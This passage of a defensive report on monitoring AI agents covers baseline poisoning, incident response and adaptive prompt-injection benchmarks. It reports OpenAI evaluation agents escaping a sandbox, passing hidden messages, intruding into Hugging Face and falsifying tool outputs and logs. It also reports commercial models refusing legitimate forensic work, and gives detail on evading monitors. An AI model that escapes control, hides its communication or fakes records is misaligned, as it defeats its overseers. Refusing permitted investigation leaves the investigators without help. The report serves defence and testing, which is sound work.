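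After a planned change, the operator can start a separate baseline for the new version of the agent, so that old and new behaviour aren't combined into one wide normal range. But the new baseline has no history at first, when the agent is least familiar. The provider could send more runs to the full audit until the baseline has enough data.

### Moving the baseline a little at a time

Axelsson noted that an attacker might teach a self-learning detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal. The moving average makes this easy to calculate. The attacker arranges for runs that stay just under the alarm limit, for example by sending invoices with more and more lines for the agent to look up. The monitor accepts each run and shifts the average towards it. If the standard deviation stays fixed at s and the alarm is at 3s, each accepted run can move the average by up to a × 3s. With a = 0.01,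 moving it by ten standard deviations takes

10s / (0.01 × 3s) ≈ 334 accepted readings

In the example, the average rises from 20 calls to 50, and the agent can then make 59 calls in one run without triggering an alarm. An attacker who doesn't know the exact limit can lower the risk of an alarm by keeping readings at two standard deviations above the average, in which case the same shift takes 500 readings.

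Kloft and Laskov proved that no attacker can move this type of baseline faster. Their detector uses many measurements at once. Its baseline is the centre of the normal data, and it raises an alarm when a new point lies more than a radius r from that centre. After i poisoned points, the centre has moved by at most

i / n radii

where n, the number of points the baseline effectively remembers, corresponds to 1/a. If the baseline never forgets anything, the limit is ln(1 + i/n) radii. Starting from 100 points, the shift that took 334 readings would then take about 2,700. But a baseline that never forgets also responds less and less to honest changes.

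These figures assume that the attacker supplies every reading. Honest runs pull the centre back, and the farther it has moved, the harder they pull. If the attacker controls a share v of the readings, the two effects balance on average when the shift reaches

v / (1 − v) radii

If the attacker controls 5% of the readings, they can move the purchasing agent's average by only about half a call, however long the attack lasts. If they control a third, they can move it by 4.5 calls. To move it by ten standard deviations, they would need to control at least 77%. A single attacker is unlikely to control 5% of a large provider's runs. But if a small company keeps its own baseline and has three suppliers, one supplier could influence a third of the data.

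Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on real web requests and 20 types of attack. When the attacker fully controlled the incoming data, the number of points they had to overwrite was at most 35% of the original baseline's 250. When honest requests also arrived, the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. The attack for which the formula gave a minimum of 15.2% failed in a simulation with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

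Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a more complex baseline, in which a detector learns how traffic on the links of a large network usually varies together. The attacker prepares to flood one route by first adding junk traffic to it, so that the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. After a week in which junk raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, it missed 24%. When the attacker instead raised the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed half.

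The detector in these tests retrained every week after discarding everything it had flagged. But in the gradual attacks with the slower growth rates, it rejected only about 5% of the junk, according to the 2009 study. The rest entered the training data and made the next week's slightly larger amount look normal.

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) poisoned neural-network detectors for industrial control systems, but judged them more robust than detectors in other fields. A thesis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against three common detection methods. An operator could make a similar estimate before letting a detector update itself.

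All of these experiments used network traffic, software files or industrial data, so their percentages don't carry over directly to agents. An agent's baseline may be easier to poison because anyone who can email the agent can influence how many steps it takes, but it may also be harder because the attacker has to get a model to produce the wanted behaviour instead of sending the data directly.

### Keeping a reference the attacker cannot move

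The most direct countermeasure is to compare the moving baseline with a fixed set of approved past runs. Suppose the provider raises an alarm whenever the two averages differ by more than one standard deviation. In the example with 334 readings, the alarm would sound after 34. However, every legitimate change also sets off the alarm eventually, and someone then has to approve a new reference set.

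The detector that Yu and colleagues built already uses a fixed profile of harmless sessions, so an attacker can't come to count as familiar just by writing often. But an honest supplier who joined last year will still count as new unless the operator updates the profile.

Whoever approves runs for the baseline needs to be careful, because in some systems later runs can't correct a mistake. *TraceAegis* is designed so that new runs can add relationships between tools to the baseline but never remove old ones. If a hijacked run is approved, the order of calls it used could remain acceptable until the operator rebuilds the baseline without that run.

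### Waiting before learning

Delaying updates to the baseline gives the operator time to discover that a run was bad. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and measuring the detector's false-positive rate on that data before the detector learns from it. If the rate exceeds a set limit, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. In their web tests, a limit of 0.5% seemed reasonable for a detector tuned to a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

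This brake also covers a case that the formula v / (1 − v) misses, because the formula assumes that the detector always accepts honest readings. Once an attacker has moved the centre far enough, some honest readings fall outside the radius and raise false alarms. If the detector leaves these readings out of its updates, they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker can move it faster. A rise in false alarms is therefore a warning sign, but a new model can cause the same rise, and the brake would then stop updates when the baseline needs them.

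For payments, a day is too short a wait before adding a run to the baseline. The real supplier may not ask about an unpaid invoice for a month, so the provider might wait five or six weeks. During that time, any legitimate change in the agent's work will keep raising alarms.

Human review is slower still and doesn't catch everything. In the experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot, analysts labelled every new training file correctly. The attacker got around this by submitting harmless files that carried a hidden pattern, in the hope that the retrained detectors would later accept malware with the same pattern. A supplier's long but honest invoice would pass review for the same reason. Sending more of these files sometimes made the attack on CADE less successful, because the retrained detector moved files with the pattern away from ordinary harmless ones. That was a side effect of how CADE works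 and may not happen with other detectors.

### Medians, and a cap on each source

Robust statistics reduce the influence of extreme values. For runs with 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 tool calls, the mean and the median are both 20. If an attacker turns the 22 into 100, the mean rises to 35.6 and the median stays at 20. The median absolute deviation does the same job for the spread:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |x − median of all x|

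It is about 1.5 for both sets of runs, whereas the standard deviation jumps from 1.6 to 36.

Rubinstein and colleagues rebuilt their traffic detector around this measure in 2009. They report that poisoning had little effect on the new version, which performed about as well as the original when nobody was attacking.

Medians protect less well against an attacker who avoids extreme values. If the attacker controls 20% of the runs and keeps them all on the high side, the median of normally distributed counts shifts by about 0.3 standard deviations, while the moving average with its alarm set at three standard deviations can shift by up to 0.75. An attacker who controls more than half of the runs can move the median as far as the alarm limit allows. Even without an attacker, if one run in ten involves a legitimate new task, the median hardly moves, and the task may keep setting off false alarms.

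The provider can limit v by capping the weight of each source in an update. If no supplier has more than 1% of the weight, one hostile supplier can move the average by at most about 0.1 calls. The cap requires reliable provenance labels, and it fails if the attacker can open accounts as fifty different suppliers. It also gives a large honest supplier with unusual invoices too little weight in the baseline, so that supplier's runs will cause more false alarms.

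Some rules should not adapt. The employee should still have to approve each new account number, however often the agent has changed account numbers in the past.

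## Responding to an alarm and reconstructing what happened

The company might respond to an alarm about the purchasing agent with a phone call, or it might shut the agent down and undo weeks of its work. Because most alarms are false, it needs some responses mild enough to use on weak evidence, and a rule for when to take stronger action.

### Five responses and their costs

The table lists the main options for the purchasing agent, starting with the least disruptive.

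| Response | What it does | Evidence that justifies it | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the action | Keeps a payment or a record change waiting until someone checks it | One alarm about an action that is hard to undo | A few minutes of staff time and a delayed payment |
| Quarantine the content | Keeps an email out of every agent's context but saves a copy for investigators | Signs of an injected instruction, even if the agent ignored it | An honest supplier's invoice waits until someone releases it |
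| Revoke credentials | Cancels the agent's access to the payment system or mailbox | Signs that an outsider has the credentials, or that the agent is misusing them | Everything else that uses the same credentials stops too |
| Stop the agent | Ends the current run and blocks new ones | A confirmed hijacked action, or fresh alarms after a quarantine | Staff process invoices by hand and sort out half-finished tasks |
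| Restore an earlier state | Returns memory and supplier records to a version from before the attack | A known entry point and time | Genuine changes since then disappear |

A rough calculation shows how much certainty each response needs. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the loss that the response would prevent, and C its cost if the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile if p × L > (1 − p) × C, or

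p > C / (C + L)

As an invented example, suppose L is $20,000. If a needless hold costs $10, the company should hold the payment whenever p exceeds 0.05%. If stopping the agent for a day costs $2,000, p has to exceed 9%, and if restoring an earlier state costs $50,000, p has to exceed 71%. For the provider with 100,000 runs a day, one alarm (1.2% likely to be real) would justify a hold and two independent alarms (13%) would justify stopping the agent, but three (65%) would not justify a restore.

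L should include only the loss that milder responses would not prevent. Once the company has held the payment, stopping the agent saves nothing unless the agent could do other damage, such as forwarding invoices to the thief. Milder responses don't always come first. A thief who has stolen the agent's payment password can make payments without the agent, so the company has to revoke the password at once.

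### Four and a half days in July

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the company's dataset-processing software. The intruder ran code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and moved into several internal server clusters. OpenAI confirmed in an August 2026 technical report that the intruder was a group of its own agents in a cybersecurity evaluation.

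An anomaly-detection pipeline exposed the attack. It uses language models to separate real signals from the daily noise in security records, and Hugging Face credits the correlation of several signals with revealing the intrusion. But the system rated the alert as less serious than it was and did not page the on-call staff, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026).

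noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's test environment and setting up a channel for commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over servers and moving through the network |
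| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching the company's source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing continued access and cleaning up |

The recovered actions span almost 108 hours, from 02:28 UTC on Thursday to 14:14 UTC on Monday. The last came after the security team had cut the intruder's network access. The agents spent the early part of that time on other companies' systems. They were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure for "roughly two and a half days", according to a passage from the company's timeline quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Neither the disclosure nor the accounts by ZenML and noze give the time of the first alert, so it is unclear how much of the delay came after detection.

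A faster response could have limited the damage. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the intruder went from running code in one container to controlling several clusters in just under 13 hours. If the first alert came early in that period, a responder would have had hours to cut the intruder off. About two thirds of the recovered actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. According to ZenML, the company also introduced critical alerts for certain behaviour patterns and a tool that flags access tokens used from unexpected places.

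The responders used the more disruptive options. They shut down the faulty dataset software, cut internal network access, revoked credentials and rebuilt the compromised servers. They also replaced credentials for clusters the intruder had not entered directly. One shared credential had given the intruder administrator rights on several clusters, so the team couldn't safely limit the clean-up to visibly damaged machines. If each cluster had had its own credential, revoking one would have caused less disruption.

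OpenAI had tried a narrower response on 4 July, after its agents' activity caused an outage. By Willison's account, it revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages the agents had left for one another, and patched the flaw they had used. By 8 July, agents in the same environment had found another way to communicate. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. The purchasing company would take a similar risk if it cancelled one payment password but let the agent keep working from poisoned notes.

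### Alarms that nobody answers

False alarms also do harm when nobody responds to them. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes a test in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations at the same time with the same methods. At one, thousands of false alarms from ordinary business activity hid the real alerts. Many of the false alarms were rated more severe than the real ones, and nobody acted on the attack. Once, staff investigating a server could not find out who owned it or what it did, so they closed the alert as a false positive.

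At the other organisation, staff responded to a medium-rated alert and isolated the three affected workstations after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. This quick response removed one way in, but other weaknesses remained. CISA continued the test on the assumption that an attacker had already got in, and eventually took over the organisation's Windows network with a password it found in a configuration file.

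The purchasing company should therefore send alarms to someone who knows its suppliers and can tell whether a change of account is plausible. CISA's testers also read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. Staff investigating the purchasing agent shouldn't discuss the case in a mailbox that the agent reads, because a hijacked agent could forward the messages.

### An investigator that will read the evidence

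To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

The team first tried commercial models over the internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish the investigators from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

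Much of the evidence was unreadable at first because the intruder had split its data into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually recovered. They found the rest after using GLM-5.2 to work out the encoding and recover the key.

A refusal can be useful to a monitor that only has to decide whether to stop a run, as it often was in the tests by Zhang, Yang and Xu. It doesn't help an investigator, who already knows that something is wrong and needs to learn what happened. Hugging Face therefore advises companies, before an incident happens, to choose and test a model they can run themselves. For the purchasing agent, the company could add emails containing injected instructions to some old traces and check that the model finds the instructions without refusing to answer or following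 them. The model should work on copies of the traces and have no access to payments, since it will read the same text that hijacked the agent.

### Records the agent could have changed

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face on the source of its evidence. The OpenAI agents had used a compromised sandbox, hosted by another provider, as a base for the attack. Hugging Face retrieved logs from this sandbox while stopping the intrusion and compared them with its own platform's records. Most victims will not get an attacker's logs, and even these covered only the actions the team could recover.

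Agents may also falsify their own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research of about 1,300 transcripts of the OpenAI agents. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made a tool call appear to return something false. The examples the investigators saw were all tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some activity logs, but the investigators did not see them successfully change the logs that the transcripts came from.

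A hijacked purchasing agent would be less likely to attempt this, but its traces should still be stored where it can't edit them, and an investigator should compare them with the bank's records. The investigator should also interpret missing evidence carefully. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left.

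### From watching servers to watching an agent

Hugging Face's infrastructure monitor could detect strange activity on the company's machines, but it had no access to the context of the attacking agents. The purchasing company can record everything its agent reads, but its servers may show nothing unusual, because the agent uses its own password to make an ordinary payment. Hugging Face's success is therefore no evidence that a similar pipeline would detect an injected email.

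Hugging Face's method of combining signals does apply here, because each step of the thief's attack also looks ordinary on its own. The severity of a combined alert should depend on both the money at risk and how unusual the run looks.

Elastic, a security software company, recommends leaving alerts on for serious outcomes, such as access to stored credentials, even when the agent is approved. Requiring the employee to approve every new account number is a similar rule. Elastic also lists signs of an automated intruder, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled attack with a malformed command, but advises against blocking anything on these signs alone. These signs would be even weaker evidence about a company's own agent, because harmless agents make the same mistakes.

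### Reconstructing the fraudulent payment

Suppose the real packaging supplier asks about its unpaid invoices three weeks after the thief's email. The company should immediately hold any further payments to the new account and ask its bank to recall the money. It should also copy the traces, emails, notes and supplier records before anyone corrects them. The investigation can then follow this order:

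1. Find the entry point. The investigator starts with the disputed payment and traces the account number back to the supplier's record, the run that changed the record, and the email. A detector such as DriftNet may suggest the step where the injection entered, but the investigator should confirm it from the logs. A search for the same account number and sender may reveal more emails or, at a software provider, other affected customers.
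2. List the affected steps. Working forward from the email, the investigator checks what the agent did in the rest of that run and which later runs read the changed record. This includes messages to sub-agents and to people outside the company. Any step that the logs can't explain stays on the list.
3. Find the stored notes. The harness quarantines the false note and anything derived from it until someone has repaired the memory.
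4. Account for the money. The investigator compares the payments in the traces with the bank's records. The company can cancel those still in the queue and may be able to recall others. Any that nobody can reverse are a loss, and the company still owes the real supplier.

The company only then knows enough to choose between a restore and a smaller repair. Restoring all the supplier records to their state three weeks earlier would erase every genuine change since. If the thief's email changed only one record, correcting that record is less disruptive, but the false account could return if the repair misses a note or another stored copy.

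If investigators instead find that the employee confirmed the new account by phone, the company can release the payment and record why the alarm was false. The supplier's next invoice then shouldn't need the same investigation.

### Reporting deadlines

Legal deadlines for reporting apply only to certain organisations and incidents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, covers breaches of personal data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Sending money to the thief might not count as such a breach, but forwarding emails that contain personal data probably would. A software provider that handles the data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. In the United States, rules adopted in 2023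 require publicly listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

A first report can be incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the last recovered action, while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. By 27 July, when it published a fuller account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), it had established that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions from cybersecurity tests.

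## Testing the monitor against attackers who adapt

After the purchasing company stops one thief, the next attempt will probably look different, because an attacker whose email fails can reword it, send it again and keep whatever works. Most benchmarks instead replay a fixed set of injections, often older than the defence under test. A high score is good evidence that the defence catches those injections, but it may still miss a reworded one.

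### How attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor stops 99% of attempts to steal a payment, and the attempts are independent, a thief who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one payment.

Real attempts are seldom independent. On some tasks, almost every wording of the attack fails, so further attempts add less than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks. An automated adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success,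 the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

An attacker who learns from failure can also succeed much more often than the formula predicts. When Chen and colleagues attacked an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the first attempt succeeded on 4% of tasks. At that rate, the formula predicts success on 28% of tasks after eight independent attempts, but eight attempts with revisions in between succeeded on 79%.

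A developer's figure for attack success therefore means little without the number of attempts. Gray Swan measured a 2.0% success rate for the newer Claude Opus 5 with fifteen attempts allowed. This suggests a large improvement over Opus 4.5, but the two tests covered different tasks. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

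### The twelve defences of 2025

The turning point for prompt injection was *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. These included Meta's Prompt Guard classifier, known-answer detectors, a model trained to resist injections, and prompts that mark outside text with special delimiters. Most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but according to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Human attackers reached a success rate of 100%.

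Nasr and colleagues combined automated search, reinforcement learning and human effort, and gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. Their results show that an attacker with enough skill and information can break these defences, but not how well an ordinary attacker would do.

### An attacker who sees only successes

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask. The attacker learns only how many times each text succeeded, which a thief could find out by counting the payments that arrive. In each of six rounds, a language model uses the earlier results to write one new text.

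The table shows results for nine set-ups with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, on 389 attack cases in banking, workplace messaging and travel.

| Defence | What it checks | Harmless tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 67% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Prompt Guard | Text | 63% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | Text | 65% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
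| PIGuard | Text | 44% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | Text | 47% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | Whether the task permits the tool call | 63% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Whether the action fits a plan made in advance | 49% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Where sensitive details came from | 60% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Where each detail came from | 26% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figure for adaptive attacks is sometimes lower than the figure for fixed ones because Ma and colleagues required the attacker to write something new. A real attacker would reuse the old text, so the higher figure is the better estimate.

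PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. In the banking tasks, which most resemble the purchasing agent's work, the success rate rose from zero to 56.3%, compared with 67.4% for an agent with no defence. Ma and colleagues describe one successful text that looked like an ordinary bill with a changed payee account and contained no sentence that read as an order to the agent. PIGuard passed it unaltered, and the agent paid the bill.

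Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more open. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31% where the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 54% where outside text determined what to do. The last figure comes from only 24 cases. "Deal with the invoices" leaves a great deal open, and the employee could reduce the risk by naming the suppliers and the accounts to pay.

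A low attack success rate can also be due to the model rather than the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so almost any filter would have looked effective. Even the adaptive attack reached only 1.8%.

### When the fixed test ranks agents wrongly

Chen and colleagues use injections from BrowseSafe++ as starting points for an adaptive attacker with more information. After each failure, one model reviews what the agent did and another revises the injection. The attacker gets up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The table separates attacks that only corrupt the agent's answer from those that change something, such as a file or a message.

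| Agent's model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Corrupting the answer | Changing something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
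| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

A company choosing a model by the first column would have rated Kimi K2 above Sonnet 5. Once the attackers adapted, Kimi K2 was the most vulnerable of the seven models and Sonnet 5 was by far the least. The last column matters most to the purchasing company, because a thief needs the agent to change a record or send a payment.

Chen and colleagues then put their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but the attacker could revise those injections too.

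| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts per task from about 10 to 17. Nearly all the successful attacks (848 of 862) used pages that the detector had passed as clean. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed the attack.

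### Pop-ups whose danger is out of sight

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested agents on pages with an innocent-looking pop-up, such as a request to sign in again. The pop-up's button links to an attacker's address that doesn't appear in the screenshot. The attacker knows how the defence works and gets up to ten rounds of feedback, but cannot read its weights.

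Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and against those that also read a list of page elements. This high rate is due more to the agents' existing vulnerability than to adaptation. With no defence, the original pop-ups already succeeded 92% and 89% of the time respectively, and most of the defences made little difference.

The informative cases are the few defences that worked at first. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, had limited attack success to 16% against agents that also read page elements. After the attacks were adapted, their success rate rose to 81%. Most of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, and plain borders in the screenshots had pushed many pages past the check's limit. SnapGuard had therefore been detecting attacks through features that an attacker could remove by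 redesigning the page.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. It then stopped all the original attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for screenshot agents and 77% for other agents. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. They report no new adaptive attacks against the retrained version, so its perfect score is another result on fixed attacks.

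### Getting past the monitor and still persuading the agent

An attack on a monitored agent has to do two things at once:

attack success = share of attempts that pass the monitor × share of those that the agent obeys

Suppose a plain command gets past the detector 5% of the time, and the agent obeys half of the commands that get through. A disguised version gets past 60% of the time, but the agent obeys only a tenth of those. The attack's success rate rises from 2.5% to 6%, a much smaller increase than the twelvefold rise in the detector's miss rate.

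This trade-off appears in AgentWatcher's own adaptive tests. Wang and colleagues tried four hand-written ways of misleading the monitor's language model, and two automated searches for attacks that would fool both the monitor and the agent. With the monitor, each method succeeded 3% to 9% of the time. Without it, the searches succeeded 55% and 60% of the time, and the hand-written attacks 21% to 28%. Simple attacks on the same task had succeeded 32% of the time, so the text added to mislead the monitor seems to have made the hand-written attacks slightly less effective against the agent.

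These results are good, but they come from a single code-completion dataset, not from an agent with tools, and the designers ran the tests themselves. Ma and colleagues note that a 2020 study in image recognition broke thirteen defences that had already been through adaptive evaluation.

The trade-off also gives less protection when the agent's job is to act on outside text. An agent that pays bills will act on a plausible bill, so the attacker loses little by leaving out commands. PIGuard's result on the banking tasks is an example.

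### Why checks on permissions may fare better

In *AutoDojo*, the four defences that limit the agent's actions withstood attacks better than the text filters. A filter's decision depends on wording, which the attacker can change freely. ROPE instead checks whether a payee's account number came from the user or from outside content, and rewording an email doesn't change where the number came from.

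Checking an agent's actions is not enough by itself to stop adaptive attacks. DeAction, one of the defences in the web-agent benchmark, has a model judge whether each proposed click fits the user's task. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 88% of the time on screenshot agents, up from 61%. The model judges from a screenshot that includes the attacker's pop-up, so the attacker can use the pop-up to justify the click.

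Progent lies between these two designs. Ordinary code enforces its rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them after reading tool results. Narisetty and colleagues aimed an adaptive attack at the rule-writing model. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the rules, and repeated the study three times. The average attack success rate was 25.8% with no defence, 4.2% with Progent against the fixed attack, and 2.6% with Progent against the adaptive attack.

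This evidence is encouraging but thin. Narisetty and colleagues wrote only one type of adaptive attack, and they suspect that the disguise meant for the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to comply with the attack. In one of the three areas tested, no attack succeeded even without Progent. The researchers also work for a company that builds security tools on this principle, though they state the limits plainly.

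The evidence in *AutoDojo* also has limits. Several of its authors also created ROPE. For Progent and DRIFT, the attacker practised against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, which probably made those two defences look somewhat stronger than they are. The twelve defences of 2025 included no system that enforces permissions, so such systems have yet to face an attacker as well equipped as the one those twelve faced.

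Permission checks can also reduce the number of harmless tasks an agent completes and increase the number of model calls, which attack success rates don't measure. With CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini completed only 26% of harmless tasks. Progent barely reduced completion on those tasks, but with it the agent completed fewer than 7% of the AgentDyn tasks, which require following helpful outside instructions. With ROPE, the agent completed 43% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 47% for an undefended agent, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. In the Qwen study, Progent needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

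An attacker can also look for ways to do harm within the rules. If the purchasing company lets a supplier's email set the amount of an invoice, a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can't redirect a payment but might inflate one. Permission checks also don't prevent the harm caused when an employee acts on a misleading summary.

### How much the tests give away

Many of these tests arguably give the attacker too many advantages. The thief doesn't see the purchasing agent's reasoning or the monitor's score. Researchers also reset the test environment after every failure, while a real company might block the sender or fix the weakness.

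The first part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because Ma and colleagues' attacker got past PIGuard without such information. When the researchers told it why each attempt had failed and showed it PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it concentrated on avoiding the filter and wrote less persuasive texts. More rounds helped only a little, raising the success rate from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve. But each round tests each text against several different user requests, so six rounds involve many attacked runs.

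The second part carries more weight. Suppose each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability s and raises an alarm with probability d, and that the first alarm ends the attack for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

s / (s + d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (s) and a 50% chance of being detected (d), an attacker who is blocked at the first alarm has about a 2% chance of ever succeeding, compared with 63% over a hundred attempts if the company ignores the alarms. A monitor that catches only half of all attempts could therefore protect the company well, provided someone acts on the alarms and the attacker can't return under another name.

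Both conditions are hard to meet, because most alarms are false, which makes a real one easy to dismiss, and a new email address is free. The attacker can also practise on their own computer, since ProtectAI's classifier and Prompt Guard are free to download. They can try a hundred versions of an attack there and send only the best. Zhang and colleagues refined pages against one model, then showed them unchanged to agents running two other models behind the same defences. The attacks succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average. Part of that success must be because most of the defences did little in the first place.

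Keeping its rules and thresholds private helps a company, because the attacker then has to practise on an imperfect copy of the monitor. The company shouldn't count on this secrecy, because employees leave and software suppliers publish documentation.

### A test the company could run

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. They would measure how often attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much the monitor slows it down. A similar test for the purchasing agent could use simulated payments and invented suppliers.

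1. Hold back whole tasks. The developers tune the monitor on some types of request, such as routine invoices, and the testers use others, such as refunds. The testers should also keep back the newest attacks. In BrowseSafe++, 133 of the 614 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal appeared for the first time in 2026, so a detector trained on older examples can face a realistic test on later ones.

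2. State what the attacker knows and can do. One round could allow a stranger who sees only whether a payment arrives, and another a former employee who knows the rules. Narisetty and colleagues would also let the attacker try to forge source labels and to win over the person who approves actions. If the monitor learns from past runs, the attacker should have time to influence its baseline first.

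3. Report success by number of attempts. Figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts show whether the monitor stops attackers or only delays them. A separate figure should count successes before the first alarm. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate at a given budget is below 1%, the company needs about 300 separate attack cases without a success. A hundred attempts on one case still count as one case.

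4. Measure false alarms on difficult harmless cases. Zhang and colleagues' detectors raised no alarms on clean pages or ordinary cookie banners, yet the retrained WARD flagged most harmless pop-ups for one type of agent. The purchasing agent's test needs honest suppliers who really have changed banks, including some who write clumsily or in a hurry.

5. Run the same tasks with no monitor. The comparison shows how much of the protection comes from the model, and how much useful work the monitor prevents. It should include the cost of model calls, the delay to payments and the number of approvals per day.

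6. Repeat the test after each change to the model, tools, prompts or monitor. The testers should replay the attacks that worked last time and then let the attacker adapt again. A replay alone would show only that the developers had fixed the old attacks.
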